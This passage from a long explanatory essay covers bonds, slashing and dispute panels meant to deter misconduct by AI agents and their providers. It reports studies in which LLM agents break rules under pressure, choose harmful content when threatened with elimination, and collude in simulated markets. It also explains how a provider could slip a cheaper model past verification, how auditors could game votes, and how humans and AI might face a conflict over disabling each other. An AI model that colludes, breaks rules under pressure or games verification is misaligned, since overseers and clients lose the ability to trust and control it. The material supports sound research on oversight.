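They prefer to split the reward equally among everyone who files a valid challenge, so a checker gains almost nothing from its place in the queue. Under their formulas, this can require more money than the fair draw because every checker carries out its own dispute. Ten checkers with costs of $12 each would need $120 in total. But checkers no longer have to outbid each other to be paid.

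The incentive to check also depends on how much of a forfeited bond goes to the checker. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, reports that most rollup projects say they give challengers nearly all of a forfeited deposit, while Arbitrum's documentation guarantees only 1%, although its governing body can award more. One percent of the clinic provider's $200 bond would be $2, so a $2 check would break even only if every order were fraudulent. A small percentage is less of a problem for rollups because their deposits are far larger. One advantage of a low share is that a cheat who secretly controls a checker recovers less of its own bond.

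### Running a language model again

Dispute games, like *PeerReview*, require that the same input always produce the same output. Language models often don't meet this requirement, even when the software always picks the word the model rates highest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times under this setting.

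The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, adds 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split a model's sums into many parts, and the order in which they combine them can depend on how many other customers' requests are running. The difference is usually tiny, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that word may change too.

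*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose outputs others can verify by running the model again. The service controls its hardware and software so tightly that every run gives identical results, because a difference of even one bit would make honest disagreement hard to tell from dishonesty. Ordinary model-serving software is also moving toward repeatable results. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular packages, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a way of computing that doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. The paper's own system generates text in the usual way, checks it for deviations and redoes any part that doesn't match. The checking can be limited to work that needs exact repetition, such as audits.

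Exact repetition generally requires both sides to use the same type of processor and the same software. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that tolerates some differences. A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider shares its seed, a checker can work out which token its own copy of the model would have chosen at each point. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token was from being the checker's own choice. Rounding produces smaller gaps than a different model does.

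The checker feeds in the finished text and evaluates every position at once instead of writing the answer again. In practice, this handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing does. At that speed, rechecking one answer in ten would add roughly 2% to 3% to the computing bill.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with about a million tokens per setup. When they simulated a provider that saves money by storing the model's numbers in 4 bits each, the method distinguished this from honest service almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Two tokens were enough if the provider also sent compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Subtler shortcuts, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect from the text alone.

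Differences in hardware can hide the smallest changes. With one of the three models, the basic version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when it had to accept results from two types of processor. It could reliably detect the increase when the checker and provider used the same setup. Karvonen and colleagues also found that giving more weight to rare large gaps restored much of the lost accuracy.

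The seed method closes a loophole in fingerprinting. With fingerprints alone, a provider could write any text, run the proper model over it and send genuine fingerprints, which would show that the model had processed the text but not that it had generated it.

These findings are statistical, which is a problem if a bond depends on them. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their method at a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch of text. If every alarm triggered forfeiture, an honest provider would lose its bond about once every 100 batches. A contract could require more text before the bond is forfeited, but a single glove order may not contain enough. Pooling many orders can show that a provider has been using a cheaper model, but not which orders it affected.

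The checker also needs its own copy of the model, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a copy, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

### Work with no exact answer

Running the model again can't settle whether the agent gave the manager good advice or treated a supplier fairly, so some designs pay a panel to vote on such questions. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes panels of programs, language models and people to audit a model's written reasoning. TRUST splits the reasoning into small segments and sends each one to a suitable type of auditor, such as a program for arithmetic or a person for a difficult judgement. The auditors first submit hashes of their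 votes and reveal the votes later, so they can't copy one another.

Auditors earn a reward for correct votes and may lose part of their stake for incorrect ones. In an example by Huang and colleagues, a correct vote earns 6 units and an incorrect vote has up to a 50% chance of losing 8. An honest auditor who is right 70% of the time can expect to earn at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per segment. A malicious auditor who is always wrong can expect to lose up to 4.

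The example leaves out an auditor who approves everything without reading it. Huang and colleagues estimate elsewhere that 70% to 85% of the segments in typical reasoning are correct. Under the same payment rule, this auditor would earn between 3 and 4.5 units, at least as much as the honest auditor. TRUST lowers an auditor's reputation after incorrect votes, but this auditor would escape detection by being right at least as often as the honest one.

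Huang and colleagues recognise that auditors can profit from rubber-stamping, and suggest planting errors of varying difficulty and looking for auditors whose approval rate never changes. This might take many planted errors. If 85% of ordinary segments are correct and missing a planted error is penalised no more heavily than any other mistake, more than one segment in six would have to be a planted error for careful work to pay better than rubber-stamping. A heavier penalty for missing planted errors would lower that proportion.

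In the paper's main experiment, TRUST judged 72.4% of 200 examples with known answers correctly, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote of language models. When 20% of the votes were flipped to imitate corrupt auditors, TRUST's accuracy fell to 63.4% and the majority vote's to 61.4%. TRUST's lead therefore shrank from 3.7 percentage points to 2, although the paper says it widens as corruption increases.

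A second experiment tested whether models favour their own reasoning. The most accurate single auditor, GPT-OSS-20B, was right 60.9% of the time but approved its own work far more readily than another model's. TRUST removed this bias, but its accuracy was only 34.1%. Huang and colleagues also tried the full system with 15 doctoral students and ten school-level mathematics problems. It did better than the students alone, but ten problems are too few to conclude much. Splitting up the reasoning is also slow, because it takes five steps before any auditor sees a segment, and each step can take a language model 30 to 90 seconds.

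These experiments had answer keys, but real disputes usually don't, so the obvious way to decide which votes were "incorrect" is to compare them with the panel's majority. Huang and colleagues worry about free riders whose careless votes "happen to align with consensus", which suggests that votes would in practice be judged by agreement with the panel. Rewarding agreement can penalize the auditor who did the best work when the majority is wrong.

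Suppose one of three auditors has found a subtle breach, and each of the other two has a 30% chance of noticing it. If she votes "breach", she has a 51% chance of being in the majority, because at least one colleague must also have noticed it. If she votes "no breach", the chance is 91%. With the payments in Huang and colleagues' example, and minority votes treated as incorrect, she would earn an average of 1.1 units by voting honestly and 5.1 by voting "no breach".

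The same rule works well when a breach is obvious, because each auditor expects the others to see it. The danger is greatest when the breach is subtle, which is when a client would most want a panel. It may be worse if the auditors are copies of one language model with the same blind spots.

Peer prediction, which Zhao and colleagues adapt for blockchains, tries to correct this by paying for more than agreement. It typically scores each report by how well it predicts another checker's report, and gives more credit when two checkers agree on something unexpected. Two auditors who independently reported the subtle breach would earn much more than two who approved the order. This gives the careful auditor a reason to report what she found, provided a colleague is reasonably likely to have found it too. Zhao and colleagues claim their version can also withstand collusion and inaccurate assumptions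 about how common errors are.

Another option is to score auditors only on planted cases with known answers and to pay a flat fee for the rest. An auditor who can't tell which cases are planted has no reason to guess how her colleagues will vote. But somebody has to write the planted cases and keep them secret, and they cover only the kinds of misconduct the writer has thought of.

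## Whether the threat of loss changes what an agent does

Even if a checker catches every breach, the bond won't deter anyone unless the prospect of losing it changes how they behave. For the clinic's orders, the bond could influence the company that runs the agent or the agent itself.

### Two ways a bond can work

The provider is easier to influence with a bond than the language model is, because the provider knows it posted the bond and wants the money back. It can choose a better model, test the agent for longer or block risky actions. The bond can work this way even if the language model has no information about it.

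Suppose the agent breaks a rule by mistake on 5% of orders, and more testing would cut that rate to 1%. The bond is $100, and the provider loses it after 60% of breaches and 2% of honest orders, as before. Each breach that testing prevents saves the provider $58 on average, so the testing is worth 4% of $58, or $2.32 per order. A provider with 10,000 orders a year could profitably spend up to $23,200 on the testing. Without the bond, its only reason to pay for the testing would be the risk of complaints and lost customers.

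A bond would also affect which model the provider chooses. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 economic tasks, such as trading and setting wages, in which a target or another party pushed the agent toward breaking a rule. GLM-5 broke the rule in 8.5% of the actions it took, GPT-5.4 in 10.7% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 40.6%. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because these tasks were built to tempt the agent. But differences this large would give a bonded provider a good reason to pay for a safer model.

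The provider also controls the agent's goals and tools. In one group of portfolio tasks, none of the eight models exceeded a limit on holdings when a user asked them to, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a target return to reach. A provider with money at risk could make the trading software reject orders that exceed the limit.

Companies that run blockchain validators seem to have responded to slashing with safeguards of this kind, but no comparable record exists for companies that run AI agents.

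A bond can influence the agent itself only if the agent has information about the bond, values what it would lose and acts on this while it works. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed between tasks, so if the provider loses its bond on Monday, the agent will behave the same way on Tuesday unless someone adds the loss to its instructions or memory, or trains the model on it. The provider usually controls the instructions, memory and training.

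With some software, only the provider can respond to a threat of loss. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that when trading programs rigidly follow strategies their firms wrote, the firms are the real participants in the market. Threatening such a program with a loss would be pointless, because the threat could only matter to an agent that chooses between courses of action.

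### Experiments with penalties

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put ten language models in a simulated social media market. In each round, a model read about a real viral event, chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or false claims about a public figure. The instructions warned that harmful memes could lead to removal.

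The penalty was large enough to make harmless memes the better choice. In a suitable community, a meme with a base value of 100 earned 600 karma. The simulation removed 30% of harmful memes, and a removed meme earned nothing and lost 400 karma. A harmful meme therefore earned 0.7 × 600 − 0.3 × 400 = 300 karma on average, half as much as a harmless one of the same base value. Harmful memes tended to have slightly higher base values, but in all 98 events the best harmful meme had a lower expected return than the best harmless one.

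Even so, the models chose harmful memes between 26% and 79% of the time. When the instructions added pressure, including a rule that the simulation would eliminate any model that missed a karma target, the rate rose in all ten models, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues think the models overestimated the rewards of provocative memes. If so, the penalty was large enough to deter models that estimated those rewards correctly.

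Increasing the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50% did not reduce harmful choices. The rate went from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral instructions and from 40.4% to 42.6% under pressure, and both changes were within the margin of error. The odds still had some effect, since four models under pressure chose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often when the chance of removal fell to 20%.

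In a tournament among the ten models, the models chose harmful memes 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal and 63.3% of the time after a round with one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal does not deter the models. But models that post more harmful memes also tend to have more posts removed, so the comparison doesn't show that removal made any model choose harmful memes more often.

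The mix of models could account for about 5 to 16 points of the 29-point gap. This estimate assumes that each model ignored removals and chose harmful memes at its average rate in the tournament, which ranged from 22% to 92% across models. If the simulation removed 30% of harmful posts and nothing else, harmful memes would make up 60% of choices after a removal and 44% otherwise. With the removal rates recorded in the tournament, which seem to include posts removed for other reasons, the figures would be 50% and 45%. Even allowing for this mix, nothing in the data suggests that a penalty in one round made the next one safer.

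In a controlled comparison with three models, a calmly worded rule that poor results would lead to elimination raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Neither threatening language alone nor a higher target had a clear effect. A bond differs from the elimination rule because it punishes breaches rather than poor results. A provider that posts a bond may therefore undermine it by threatening to replace its agent for missing a sales target.

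Slight evidence also suggests that having something to lose restrained the models. When the same three models advised a client instead of playing for their own karma, they chose harmful memes 9.1 percentage points more often on average, mostly because Gemini 3 Flash did so much more often. But the share of those cases in which they mentioned harm or risk was also 12.6 percentage points higher. Giving an agent a personal stake might therefore make its written reasoning less useful to an investigator.

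In the same project, Sakib and colleagues trained a small model to block harmful posts before publication, as a bonded provider might do. They report that it made the right decision 97.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best untrained model. However, its input included the label that marked each meme as harmful or not, so the high score is weak evidence that the model can identify harmful memes itself. On two outside collections of memes, it was right about 76% and 59% of the time.

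Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied a game economists use to measure cooperation. Four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains. A player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens better off than by contributing them all. In a second version, players see the contributions and can then punish each other, paying one token to take three from someone else. Four such punishments would cancel the 12-token advantage.

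In earlier experiments with people, the option to punish raised average contributions in the final round from 3 tokens to about 15. Teo ran the game with six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their final contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower when punishment was available.

The models may not have been told about the threat. The printed instructions for deciding how much to contribute do not mention punishment and list only each player's past contributions and the model's own earnings. If the models were given nothing else, a punished model would have been told that it had earned less, but not why.

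The punishments also often fell on the wrong players. Three of the six models tended to punish those who had contributed more, and only the largest leaned toward punishing those who had contributed less. This resembles a bond scheme that often takes honest agents' bonds by mistake, so that honesty offers little protection. The software counted unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so the recorded punishments may be too low.

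Teo found that the models barely adapted as the game went on. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round without punishment, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly on average. The largest model did contribute 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when its instructions said that the game had no fixed end, but it rarely changed its contribution when told that the final round had arrived. A clear description of the bond might therefore affect such a model more than losing the bond would.

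Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that penalties can reduce collusion. They simulated markets in which language models ran competing firms and could collude by dividing the markets between them. Without any rules, half of the runs had severe collusion. Banning collusion in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program looked for evidence of coordination and imposed penalties from a published set of rules, severe collusion fell to about 6% of runs.

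### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what the agents could know beforehand and in how closely the penalties followed the misconduct.

| Experiment | Information about the penalty | When it was imposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | A warning that harmful memes could lead to removal | At random, after 30% of harmful posts | No sign of safer choices after a removal |
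| Teo | None in the printed contribution instructions | When other agents chose to punish, often against generous players | Contributions fell slightly |
| Syrnikov and colleagues | Published rules and penalties | When a program found evidence of coordination | Severe collusion fell from 50% to about 6% of runs |

The pattern suggests that an agent is more likely to respond to the threat of loss when it can see the rule and when consequences reliably follow a violation, but three experiments with different tasks and models can't establish this. In the simulated markets, the enforcement program also told the models what they had done wrong, and this feedback may have caused some or all of the improvement. Researchers could separate the effects of loss and feedback by giving the same agent the same tasks with no bond, with a bond it has been told about, and with the same warnings but no bond.

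Results from small models may not apply to larger ones. Teo cites a 25-model benchmark in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, something the Qwen models did not do. This suggests that more capable models look ahead. An agent that looks ahead may take a bond into account, but it may also be better at finding breaches that nobody will notice. In *MemeEconomy*, some of the more capable models had among the largest increases in harmful choices under pressure, including Qwen3-235B (26 points) and GPT-5.1 (22 points).

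The penalties were also only losses of karma or tokens, which are worth nothing after the experiment, and the models may have treated them as part of a game. Claude Opus 5's reasoning about refunds in the vending simulation is at most weak evidence that current models take penalties into account.

### Letting AI systems own assets

An agent that cares only about its own prospects has no reason to protect a bond that belongs to its provider. One response is to let AI systems own something they could lose. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a broad case for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that humans and future systems that pursue long-term goals people do not share would, by default, be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best by disabling the other, whatever the other did, though both would be better off if neither did.

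One proposal is to give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period, and each side would lose the value of future trade if it attacked the other. The proposal's proponents think that a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict because it would not create this shared interest in continued trade.

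The prospect of losing future income could keep the clinic's agent honest, as it does Becker and Stigler's well-paid inspector. If the agent kept $2 from every order and expected another 500 orders, dismissal would cost it up to $1,000. This would far outweigh a $40 gain from cheating, provided that the agent still existed for those orders and wanted the money.

An agent with little to lose is harder to deter. A new agent with $5 in its account can lose only $5, so a $40 fraud would be profitable even if detection were certain. Lawyers call people in this position "judgment-proof", because a court can order them to pay but cannot collect. The agent would have to save up before anyone trusted it with valuable work, or borrow its bond as the cashier would.

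Money may also be irrelevant to the agent's goal. In Becker's formula, a fine deters someone only because they value income. If an agent's only aim is a high score on a test, losing money deters it only if the loss makes that score harder to reach.

Supporters of AI property can reply that almost any long-term goal requires resources such as computing time, so most agents would have some use for money. This argument is less convincing when a single act of cheating would achieve the goal, because the agent would not need the money afterward. It is also unclear who would bear the loss when a provider runs a thousand copies of an agent that share one account.

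A more immediate danger with agents like the clinic's is that a provider could put $50 in its agent's name and claim that the agent alone was responsible for any damage. The agent's ownership of assets would then protect the provider from claims by the people it had harmed. The law could prevent this by making the provider liable for any damage the agent's assets did not cover.

### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

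Even without a bond, a provider that cheats can lose its reputation. But a better reputation also attracts more business, which gives the provider more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* models this tradeoff. The decision-maker in the model maximizes profit, so the results apply most directly to whoever controls the agent.

The model uses these quantities:

- v is the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in one period. It increases with the agent's rating and with the length of its track record.
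- θ is the share of v that the agent could steal.
- f is the fee it earns for honest work, as a share of v.
- κS is the stake it must post, as a share of v.
- κR is the fixed cost of starting again after cheating, for example under a new name.
- a is the cost of locking up one dollar of stake for the period.

Ignoring the cost of providing good service, the profit for the current period is

- from cheating, (θ − κS)v − κR
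- from honest work, (f − aκS)v

The model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. The two profits are equal when

κS = (θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a)

The myopic staking threshold is the stake above which cheating pays less than honest work, even for an agent with no concern for the future. It is called myopic because it ignores everything after the current period.

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 a month and could steal half of it. Its monthly fee and the cost of restarting are each $500, or 5% of the value handled, and locking up money costs 2% a month. The threshold is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05)/0.98, or about 41%, so the agent must post a bond of about $4,080. If it steals $5,000, it loses the bond and pays $500 to restart, which leaves about $420. Honest work also leaves about $420, after subtracting about $80 for the locked money from the fee.

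The cost of locking up money raises this threshold because *Tempting the Agent* counts that cost only for honest agents. The earlier calculation counted it for cheats as well, so it canceled out of the bond condition.

In practice the stake would have to be larger. If a cheating agent lost its stake only 60% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.40/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 69% of the value handled, which is more than the agent could steal. If providing good service cost the agent 2% of the value handled, the original threshold would also rise, from 41% to 43%.

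Reputation can lower the requirement, because a cheat also gives up future fees. *Tempting the Agent* derives simple formulas for an extreme case in which the agent's reputation stays the same as long as it is honest. Suppose the agent treats a dollar next month as worth 85 cents today. A $500 monthly fee that continues forever is then worth 500/(1 − 0.85), or $3,333. Without a stake, stealing $5,000 and paying $500 to restart brings in $4,500, so the agent does better to steal. (These figures leave out anything it could earn under its new name.)

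A less established agent that handles only $1,000 a month would stay honest. Its future fees are worth $333, and it would have to spend the entire $500 it could steal on restarting. With these numbers, the agent becomes dangerous only as it grows and gains clients' trust.

This can reverse if the agent is patient. If it values next month's dollar at 95 cents, the larger agent's future fees are worth $10,000, far more than it could steal. A better reputation makes honesty more attractive when the agent values next month's dollar at more than 90 cents, and theft more attractive when it values it at less. At 85 cents, a 15% stake would be enough to keep the larger agent honest, well below the myopic threshold of 41%.

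A stake also reduces the value of staying honest, because the agent bears the cost of keeping it in place. If each staked dollar costs 2 cents a month, an agent that values next month's dollar at 99 cents would treat that cost as a loss of $2 over time, but would lose only $1 if the dollar were slashed. Raising the stake would then reduce the advantage of honesty. *Tempting the Agent* shows that, in the extreme case, this can't turn an honest agent into a cheat as long as the fee covers the cost of the stake. A 5% fee covers that cost until the stake reaches 250% of the value handled.

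These results also depend on whether an agent can keep its name after a theft. Suppose an agent has a rating of 0.9 out of 1 and an equally strong track record. If one terrible review counts for 5% of the rating, the rating falls to 0.855. Under the formula in the paper's numerical examples, an agent that keeps its name then loses only about 2.5% of its business. If it had to start again under a new name, it would lose nearly all of its business, because a new name in those examples starts with about 1% of the maximum.

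Forcing a cheat to start again can punish it more than a bad review would, even when new names are easy to get. But this works only if rebuilding a reputation takes time, and fake reviews can shorten that time. A marketplace that lets agents keep their names should give a proven theft far more weight than an ordinary complaint. *Tempting the Agent* relies on theory and numerical examples, so it can't show how real providers weigh stolen money against future fees.

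### One bond behind many tasks

A provider may use the same bond for several orders to save money. Suppose a $200 bond covers ten orders, and the provider would gain $40 by cheating on each. The bond is far larger than the $69 needed for a single order in the earlier example, but the provider can lose it only once, however many orders it cheats on.

Even if detection were certain, an agent that cheated on all ten would take in $400 and lose $200. The table is based on a 60% chance of proving each breach, and a single proven breach forfeits the whole bond. It leaves out mistaken forfeitures.

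| Orders the provider cheats on | Gain | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $120 | −$80 |
| 2 | $80 | $168 | −$88 |
| 4 | $160 | $195 | −$35 |
| 5 | $200 | $198 | $2 |
| 10 | $400 | $200 | $200 |

An agent can expect to lose money by cheating on one order but to make money by cheating on five or more, because the same bond covers them all. A client who looks only at her own order would overestimate how well the bond protects her, so she also needs to know how many other orders it covers.

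The provider could stop this by having no more than four orders open at a time, or by raising the bond to about $400. That is still less than the roughly $667 needed for ten separate bonds, because one proven breach would forfeit the whole shared bond. But an honest provider would also lose the whole bond if a single order were mistakenly found to be a breach. If each honest order had a 2% chance of such a mistake, the provider would have an 18% chance of losing the shared bond over ten orders. Its average loss would be $73, compared with about $13 under separate bonds.

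### Failures that happen together

A shared bond can run out even if no one intends to cheat. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2026) analyzes this problem for restaking, in which money already staked on a blockchain also serves as a bond for other services. The paper models random faults, such as a software bug that hits several services together, not deliberate cheating.

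Suppose an investor has $300 and backs three services. If she commits $100 to each, claims can never exceed $300. She could earn more in rewards by promising the same $300 to each service, but if all three failed at once, there would be $900 in claims against her $300.

Zhang and colleagues measure the risk by the variance of total claims, which is larger when the total can be far from its average. The table applies their formulas, where 1 represents an investor who commits all her money to one service. A correlation of zero means the services fail independently, and a higher correlation means they tend to fail together.

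| Services backed | Correlation | Money divided among them | Same money promised to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 55 |

When the investor divides her money among services, backing more of them lowers the risk, but correlation limits the benefit. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.5, however many services she backs. When she reuses the same money to back each service, every new service adds another claim on it. With ten services, reusing the money makes the variance 100 times as large as dividing it, whatever the correlation.

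The same problem could affect the clinic. Suppose its provider promises ten clinics up to $200 each but keeps only one $200 bond, and each clinic has a 1% chance of a valid claim in a given month. If the claims are independent, there is about a 0.4% chance of two or more in the same month, and in those months there would usually be only two. If all ten agents run on the same model and always fail together, there is a 1% chance each month of ten claims totaling $2,000, and sharing the bond equally would give each clinic $20.

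Zhang and colleagues also simulated several investment pools competing for rewards. Where the services were most likely to fail together, allowing more reuse of the same money multiplied rewards by 2.47 but average claims in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77. The pools took on more risk than a planner acting for the whole system would have chosen, partly because each pool considered its own potential claims but not the chance that they would coincide with everyone else's. The data were artificial, so the multipliers are not forecasts for real networks.

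EigenLayer, a large restaking system, now lets operators reserve parts of their stake so that two services can't claim the same money. The clinic could ask for similar terms, or at least for a limit on the total its provider promises against the bond. The clinic also needs to know when another client's claim has used up the bond, because the provider then has no deposit left to lose. The contract could suspend new orders until the provider replaces the money.

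## Collusion and gaming

A bond scheme pays people to report breaches and to judge them, and some will try to collect the money without doing the work. On a public blockchain, anyone can create new addresses at almost no cost, so one company can pose as client, checker and adjudicator in the same dispute. A provider could also pose as a client and make a claim that uses up a shared bond.

### Claiming the reward for one's own breach

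A provider that cheats can have an accomplice report it and collect the reward. The accomplice can wait until a genuine checker files a claim. Pending transactions on most public blockchains are visible before they take effect, so the accomplice can copy the claim and pay for a place ahead of it. If a share β of the bond B goes to the first valid claimant, the provider loses B but gets βB back through the accomplice, so its real penalty is (1 − β)B. The condition for deterrence becomes

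(1 − β)(p − e)B ≥ g

The table uses the clinic's original figures. It assumes that the accomplice also recovers the reward when the adjudicator takes the bond by mistake.

| Share paid to the claimant | Real penalty from a $200 bond | Smallest bond that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $69 |
| 25% | $150 | $92 |
| 50% | $100 | $138 |
| 75% | $50 | $276 |
| 90% | $20 | $690 |

A reward of half the bond doubles the bond needed. An honest provider with no accomplice still accepts a bond of at most $333, so once the reward exceeds about 79% of the bond, the bond needed is more than that provider will accept.

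One remedy is to seal the claims. A checker publishes a hash of its claim and reveals the claim an hour later, when it is too late to copy. The accomplice could file a sealed claim after every breach and reveal it only if a genuine checker appeared, so the rules must penalise anyone who never reveals a sealed claim. The provider could still report every breach itself. If those reports always succeed and the reward is half the bond, the smallest bond that deters breaches is about $83 with sealing, compared with $138 without it. Sealing also requires honest checkers to make an extra transaction and wait an hour.

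Another remedy is to let only the affected client claim against the bond. In the system that Hua and colleagues built, the contract rejects claims from anyone except the client registered for that session, so a stranger can't claim over the clinic's gloves. However, outside checkers then earn nothing from the bond, and the clinic must do the checking itself or pay someone to do it.

### Where the forfeited money should go

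*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed draft standard for hiring agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, doesn't settle the dispute over who should receive a forfeited bond. Under the draft, a client locks the payment in a contract, a provider submits a hash of its work, and an evaluator named at the start decides whether the contract pays the provider or refunds the client. The provider doesn't have to post a bond, so it loses only its fee if it does bad work. Developers can add a bond through optional "hooks", which are contracts that run before and after most steps.

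Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues that a forfeited bond should compensate the harmed client, up to the damage an adjudicator finds. Moonbeam objects to designs that destroy the money because they punish the provider but leave the client with the loss. It also expects buyers to be more willing to hire strangers if bad work reliably leads to compensation. Moonbeam has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is developing such a guarantee, for which buyers would pay a premium. Its contracts were not yet in use at publication.

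Moonbeam says the designs under discussion destroy the bond, but at least one earlier proposal did not. In April 2026, a developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion described AgentBond, which sends the forfeited bond to the client and lets two of three reviewers settle disputes.

Each destination has a drawback. In the table, the bond is $200 and the clinic has lost $40.

| Who receives the money | Advantage | Drawback |
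|---|---|---|
| The clinic, all of it | The clinic has a strong reason to check | It gains $160 from a breach, so it may provoke or invent one |
| The clinic, up to its loss | The clinic recovers its loss but makes no profit | If the provider keeps the rest, cheating may still pay |
| The checker | The bond pays for checking | The checker may be an accomplice |
| Nobody | No accomplice can recover the money | The clinic bears its loss, and the bond gives nobody a reason to check |

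Moonbeam doesn't specify what happens to the part of the bond above the damage. If the provider gets that part back, it loses $40 after 60% of breaches, an average of $24 per breach, but gains $40 from each one. The cap prevents clients from profiting but also removes the deterrent.

A mixed rule avoids most of these problems. The contract could pay $40 to the clinic and $10 to the checker, and destroy the other $150. Even if the checker were an accomplice, the provider would still lose $190. Destroying tokens tends to make the remaining ones slightly more valuable, so the $150 isn't entirely wasted. But someone has to measure the clinic's loss, and the clinic has a reason to exaggerate it.

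Paying a forfeited bond to the client is riskier if the client also judges the work, as *ERC-8183* allows. A client who has promised a $50 fee could reject good work, take the fee back and use the work anyway. If the client also received the whole $200 bond, it would have even more reason to reject good work. Destroying the bond would remove that added incentive, but the client could still get the work for free. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and their draft of *ERC-8183* includes no way to appeal.

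The provider may also secretly control the evaluator. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion raised this attack, and another replied that a contract can check that two addresses differ but not that different people control them. The second participant suggested drawing evaluators at random from a pool of people who have staked money. A provider that controls a fifth of the pool would still control the evaluator in a fifth of its jobs. It would have a majority about 10% of the time on a panel of three and about 0.4% of the time on a panel of 15, but the client would have to pay 15 evaluators instead of one.

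### Bribing a panel without paying

A larger panel makes it less likely that accomplices form a majority by chance, but the provider can also bribe members after the draw. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that can succeed at no cost to the briber. It works against panels that pay members for voting with the majority, because members then vote for the truth only if they expect the others to do so.

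Suppose 15 jurors must decide whether the clinic's agent invented two quotes, and everyone knows that it did. Each juror who votes with the majority earns $6, which Buterin calls P. The provider promises to pay $7 (P + ε) to anyone who votes "no breach" if the majority votes "breach", and nothing if the majority votes "no breach".

| | You vote "breach" | You vote "no breach" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "breach" | $6 | $7 |
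| Most others vote "no breach" | $0 | $6 |

Voting "no breach" pays more in both rows, so jurors who care only about these payments all vote that way. The provider then keeps its bond and never pays the bribe. It needs only $49 in reserve, because at most seven of the 15 jurors can be in the minority.

The jurors have to trust the briber's promise unless a smart contract holds the $49 and pays it automatically. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) study how such cheap contracts affect the computers that maintain blockchains. They note that signatures and zero-knowledge proofs can often show that the bribed party did what the briber wanted, so neither side has to trust the other.

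One defence Buterin considers is Paul Sztorc's, which is to make jurors post large deposits and to take more from the minority when the vote is close. If a juror stands to lose $100, the bribe has to exceed $106, and the provider needs about $749 in reserve instead of $49, though the provider still pays nothing if the bribe works. For a dispute over a $40 overcharge, the 15 jurors would have to lock up $1,500, which costs $15 at one cent per dollar. The deposits also increase the penalty for an honest juror who has noticed something the majority missed.

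The jurors could also try to exploit the briber. If eight vote "breach" and seven vote "no breach", the correct verdict wins and the group earns $97, compared with $90 if everyone votes honestly. But the seven earn $7 each and the eight earn only $6, so everyone wants to be among the seven. If too many switch, the provider wins and pays nothing. Buterin thought someone might find a version of this that works, but advised against counting on it.

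*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the plain voting game may be somewhat resistant to such bribes. It also discusses paying jurors in a token that would lose value if people learned the panel was corrupt. That could protect a large, closely watched decision, but one bad verdict in a small dispute about gloves would hardly affect the token's price.

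A secret ballot is a more direct obstacle to bribery, since the briber can't check how a juror voted before paying. Publishing hashes of the votes first doesn't keep them secret, because the jurors reveal the votes later. The panel's own payments also reveal who voted with the majority, so the panel would have to pay jurors privately or give everyone a flat fee. A flat fee removes the incentive that the bribe exploits, but it also removes the financial reason to vote carefully.

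Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining is in theory open to a similar bribe but has survived. He suggests that some participants may be honest enough to make attackers doubt they would succeed. The same doubt may help protect panels, though probably less so when the panelists are profit-seeking programs.

### Appeals and larger panels

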